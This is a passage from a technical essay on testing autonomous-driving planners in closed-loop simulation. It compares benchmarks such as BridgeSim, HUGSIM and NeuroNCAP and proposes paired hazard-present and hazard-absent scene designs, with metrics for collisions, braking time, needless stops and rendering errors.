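In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why planners with high open-loop scores often drive poorly in closed loop. They converted recorded drives into scenes for MetaDrive, a simulator that renders its own images instead of reconstructing the recorded ones. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the run lasted longer than the 4-second plan. This fits the calculation above, in which a single plan is informative about hazards that occur well before it ends and much less informative about later ones.

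DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, but in 8-second *BridgeSim* runs it scored 29.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3. It was also the planner with the highest hazard sensitivity in Yang and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible, because the *BridgeSim* score measures much more than the response to hazards:

score = share of the route completed × average driving score over all frames

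DiffusionDriveV2 completed 46 percent of the route and DiffusionDrive 61 percent, while their scores for avoiding collisions were similar (93.5 and 95.4). Averaging over frames also reduces the penalty for a crash. If a collision sets the score to zero in 5 of 80 frames, the average falls by only about 6 percent.

*BridgeSim* can replay the recorded traffic, let it react to the car, or add road users that behave dangerously. DiffusionDrive's collision-avoidance score was 95.4 with reactive traffic and 93.6 with dangerous traffic. But these scores are averages over two kinds of traffic that may differ by more than one hazard.

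*HUGSIM* (2024) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and renders it fast enough for real-time simulation. The benchmark has more than 400 scenarios based on over 70 recorded sequences from four datasets. The abstract does not mention matched runs without the hazard.

The AlpaSim challenge of 2026 is larger. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab test each planner on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries, and penalise collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. KE:SAI's description doesn't mention versions of these scenes without the hazards. The simulator is open and the organisers provide smaller sets of scenes for local testing, so participants could make hazard-free versions of those scenes themselves.

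| Test | Images | Same scene with and without the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNCAP* | Reconstructed | No |
| *BridgeSim* | Drawn by MetaDrive | No, only averages for different traffic |
| *HUGSIM* | Reconstructed | None described |
| AlpaSim challenge | Reconstructed | None described |
| Cercola and colleagues | Reconstructed in AlpaSim | Yes |

Failures unrelated to a hazard can also dominate benchmark totals. *Lao Siji* (2026), a challenge entry based on the driver-assistance software openpilot, reports that failures of sideways control were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions before closed-loop training. A car that leaves the road before reaching the pedestrian would count as a success if the test measured only collisions.

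### A complete paired design

A closed-loop test needs three versions of each scene, all rendered the same way and starting with the same car position, speed and motion history.

| Version | What is in the scene | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | A pedestrian in the lane | Whether the car avoids the pedestrian |
| Hazard absent | The same scene without the pedestrian | What the car would have done anyway |
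| Harmless object | A flat cover at the same spot | Whether the car brakes for any added object |

The flat cover works like the control edits in the single-frame test, because the car can drive over it safely. It differs from a pedestrian in size and shape, so a second version could place the same person on the pavement at the same distance.

The car should start far enough from the pedestrian to stop comfortably. At 8 m/s with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it needs to brake at about 1.1 m/s² to stop 2 metres short. The motion history should contain no braking.

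The tester runs each version of a scene with several random seeds. Forty scenes with three versions and five seeds make 600 runs, but the sample size is still 40 because runs of the same scene share the same street and traffic. Using the same seeds for each version keeps the random effects alike at the start, but they may no longer match once the planner's inputs differ, which happens soon.

#### Collisions and clearance

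In the hazard-absent runs, the tester checks whether the car drives through the place where the pedestrian would have been at that moment. The benefit of seeing the pedestrian is then:

collisions avoided = share of hazard-absent runs that cross the pedestrian's position − share of hazard-present runs that hit the pedestrian

If the car would have hit the pedestrian in 80 percent of runs without seeing them, but actually hits them in 30 percent, seeing the pedestrian prevents a collision in 50 percent of runs. To avoid the same selection bias as with blind plans, the tester should use a separate set of hazard-absent runs to choose the scenes that need a reaction.

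The tester should count only collisions with the added hazard and list other collisions separately. In their first experiment, Cercola and colleagues counted front collisions with any road user. The tester should also record the impact speed and the smallest clearance between the outlines of the car and the pedestrian. Scoring should end at first contact, so a car can't gain clearance by driving on after a collision.

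#### The time of first braking

*LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark for driving with hazard warnings, counts braking as starting at the first of three consecutive control steps with a brake command of at least 0.5. At 20 steps per second, this ignores very brief taps on the brake. It also misses gentle braking, so a paired test should record when the car first becomes slower than in the hazard-absent runs by more than the variation between seeds.

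The braking time shows how much room the car had left to stop. If a car at 8 m/s first slows when the pedestrian is 8 metres away, it must decelerate at 5.3 m/s² to stop 2 metres short. Runs in which the car never brakes have no braking time, so the tester should report their share separately. Leaving them out would make the planner's average reaction look faster than it is.

#### Needless stops

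The tester also has to count unnecessary stops in the hazard-absent and harmless-object runs, because a planner that never moves will never hit a pedestrian. *HABIT* (2026), a CARLA benchmark with 30,000 realistic pedestrian motions, found that some planners trade safety against excessive caution in ways that scripted tests don't reveal.

Stopping much too early is a related fault. When Cercola and colleagues steered Alpamayo 1.5's plans, the car avoided every stopped vehicle, but its closest approach had a median of 18 metres across the 24 scenes. They steered the plans the whole time to test whether the planner could brake at all. They included no hazard-free runs, so the experiment can't show how often the same setting would stop the car on a clear road.

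### How two runs drift apart

In a closed-loop pair, only the first images are certain to differ only in the hazard. If the car then drives 0.2 m/s slower in one run, the two positions are a metre apart after 5 seconds. If it also turns by one degree at 8 m/s, it moves sideways by about 0.7 metres in the same time. Once the runs diverge, the planner receives images from different positions and a different motion history in each run.

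A planner's own motion can make this drift worse. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a planner that completed five AlpaSim scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds. The developers traced this to the planner's turning history. Once a small turn entered the history, the planner kept turning. When they replayed the drives with that history set to zero, the plans stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even when the car had drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. The same feedback can affect braking. If a planner tends to hold its current speed, a problem that KE:SAI tried to remove through training, each late plan passes an almost unchanged speed on to the next.

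The difference between complete runs with and without the hazard is the hazard's total effect, including side effects. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, misses a green light and then hits another vehicle at the junction. The pedestrian set off these events, but the car did not fail to avoid the pedestrian. The tester can limit this problem by scoring only until the car has stopped for the hazard or passed it.

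The tester also has to choose how the other traffic moves. If it repeats its recorded motion, a following car may hit the test car from behind when the test car correctly brakes. If it reacts to the test car, the traffic will differ between the two runs. Neither choice is always better, but the tester should use the same one in every version and report rear impacts separately.

A tester can also combine the two methods by pausing the hazard-present run at several moments, rendering the same view without the pedestrian, and running the planner on the edited view to get a second plan. Both plans start from the same position, speed and motion history, so each pause gives a new single-frame comparison. If the planner responds only when the pedestrian is 6 metres away, these comparisons will show it.

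### Rendering errors and filmed pairs

Theodoridis and colleagues argue that reconstructed scenes are poorly suited to such tests because they replace the whole image and can confuse planners trained on real photographs. If both versions are rendered, the test no longer compares a photograph with a rendering, but the planner may still respond less to a hazard in a rendered image than in a real one.

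*NeuroNCAP* compared the planners on real and rendered images of the original drives. After 3 seconds, UniAD's displacement error rose from 1.16 metres on real images to 1.24 on rendered ones, and VAD's rose from 1.01 to 1.16. These small differences are weak evidence that the rendered images are realistic, because VAD's error had also risen only slightly when Li and colleagues gave it blank images. The detection results are better evidence, since UniAD's detection score was practically unchanged and VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Both planners also detected the added stationary vehicle at least 97 percent of the time when it was 5 to 15 metres away.

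Rendering errors are most likely when the car approaches a hazard or swerves around it, which is also when they matter most. *NeuroNCAP*'s images developed visible faults when objects were very close or the car moved far from its recorded path. In *HUGSIM*, Zhao and colleagues found that planners often mistook blurring around moving vehicles for obstacles. Removing the vehicle also removes the blur, so comparing the versions with and without the vehicle does not cancel the blur's effect. Testing with a harmless vehicle rendered in the same way, such as one driving in the next lane, would show whether the blur alone makes the car brake.

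Yang and colleagues plan to avoid invented backgrounds by filming the same place from their own vehicle with and without a pedestrian. They will reconstruct both recordings with Gaussian splatting. The pedestrian's shadow and reflections will be real, and the road behind the pedestrian will come from a recording.

Filming the scene twice would not produce an exact pair, because at 8 m/s a timing difference of a tenth of a second moves the car by 0.8 metres, and the light and traffic may change between recordings. Reconstruction lets the tester render both recordings from the same camera positions, which corrects the difference in position but not the changes in light and traffic. The simulated car can also approach quickly even if the real one filmed the pedestrian from a safe distance at low speed. A standing person is easier to reconstruct than a walking one, so the first filmed pairs may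 not include people who step into the road.

Filming is slow, but testers could use even a small set of filmed pairs, with and without a pedestrian, to check the much larger sets of edited images. They would edit the pedestrian out of the filmed image, run the planner on the result, and compare that plan with the plan for the street filmed empty. If the two plans differ by 5 centimetres, the editing error is small next to a half-metre response to the pedestrian, but if they differ by 40 centimetres, most of that response could come from the edit.
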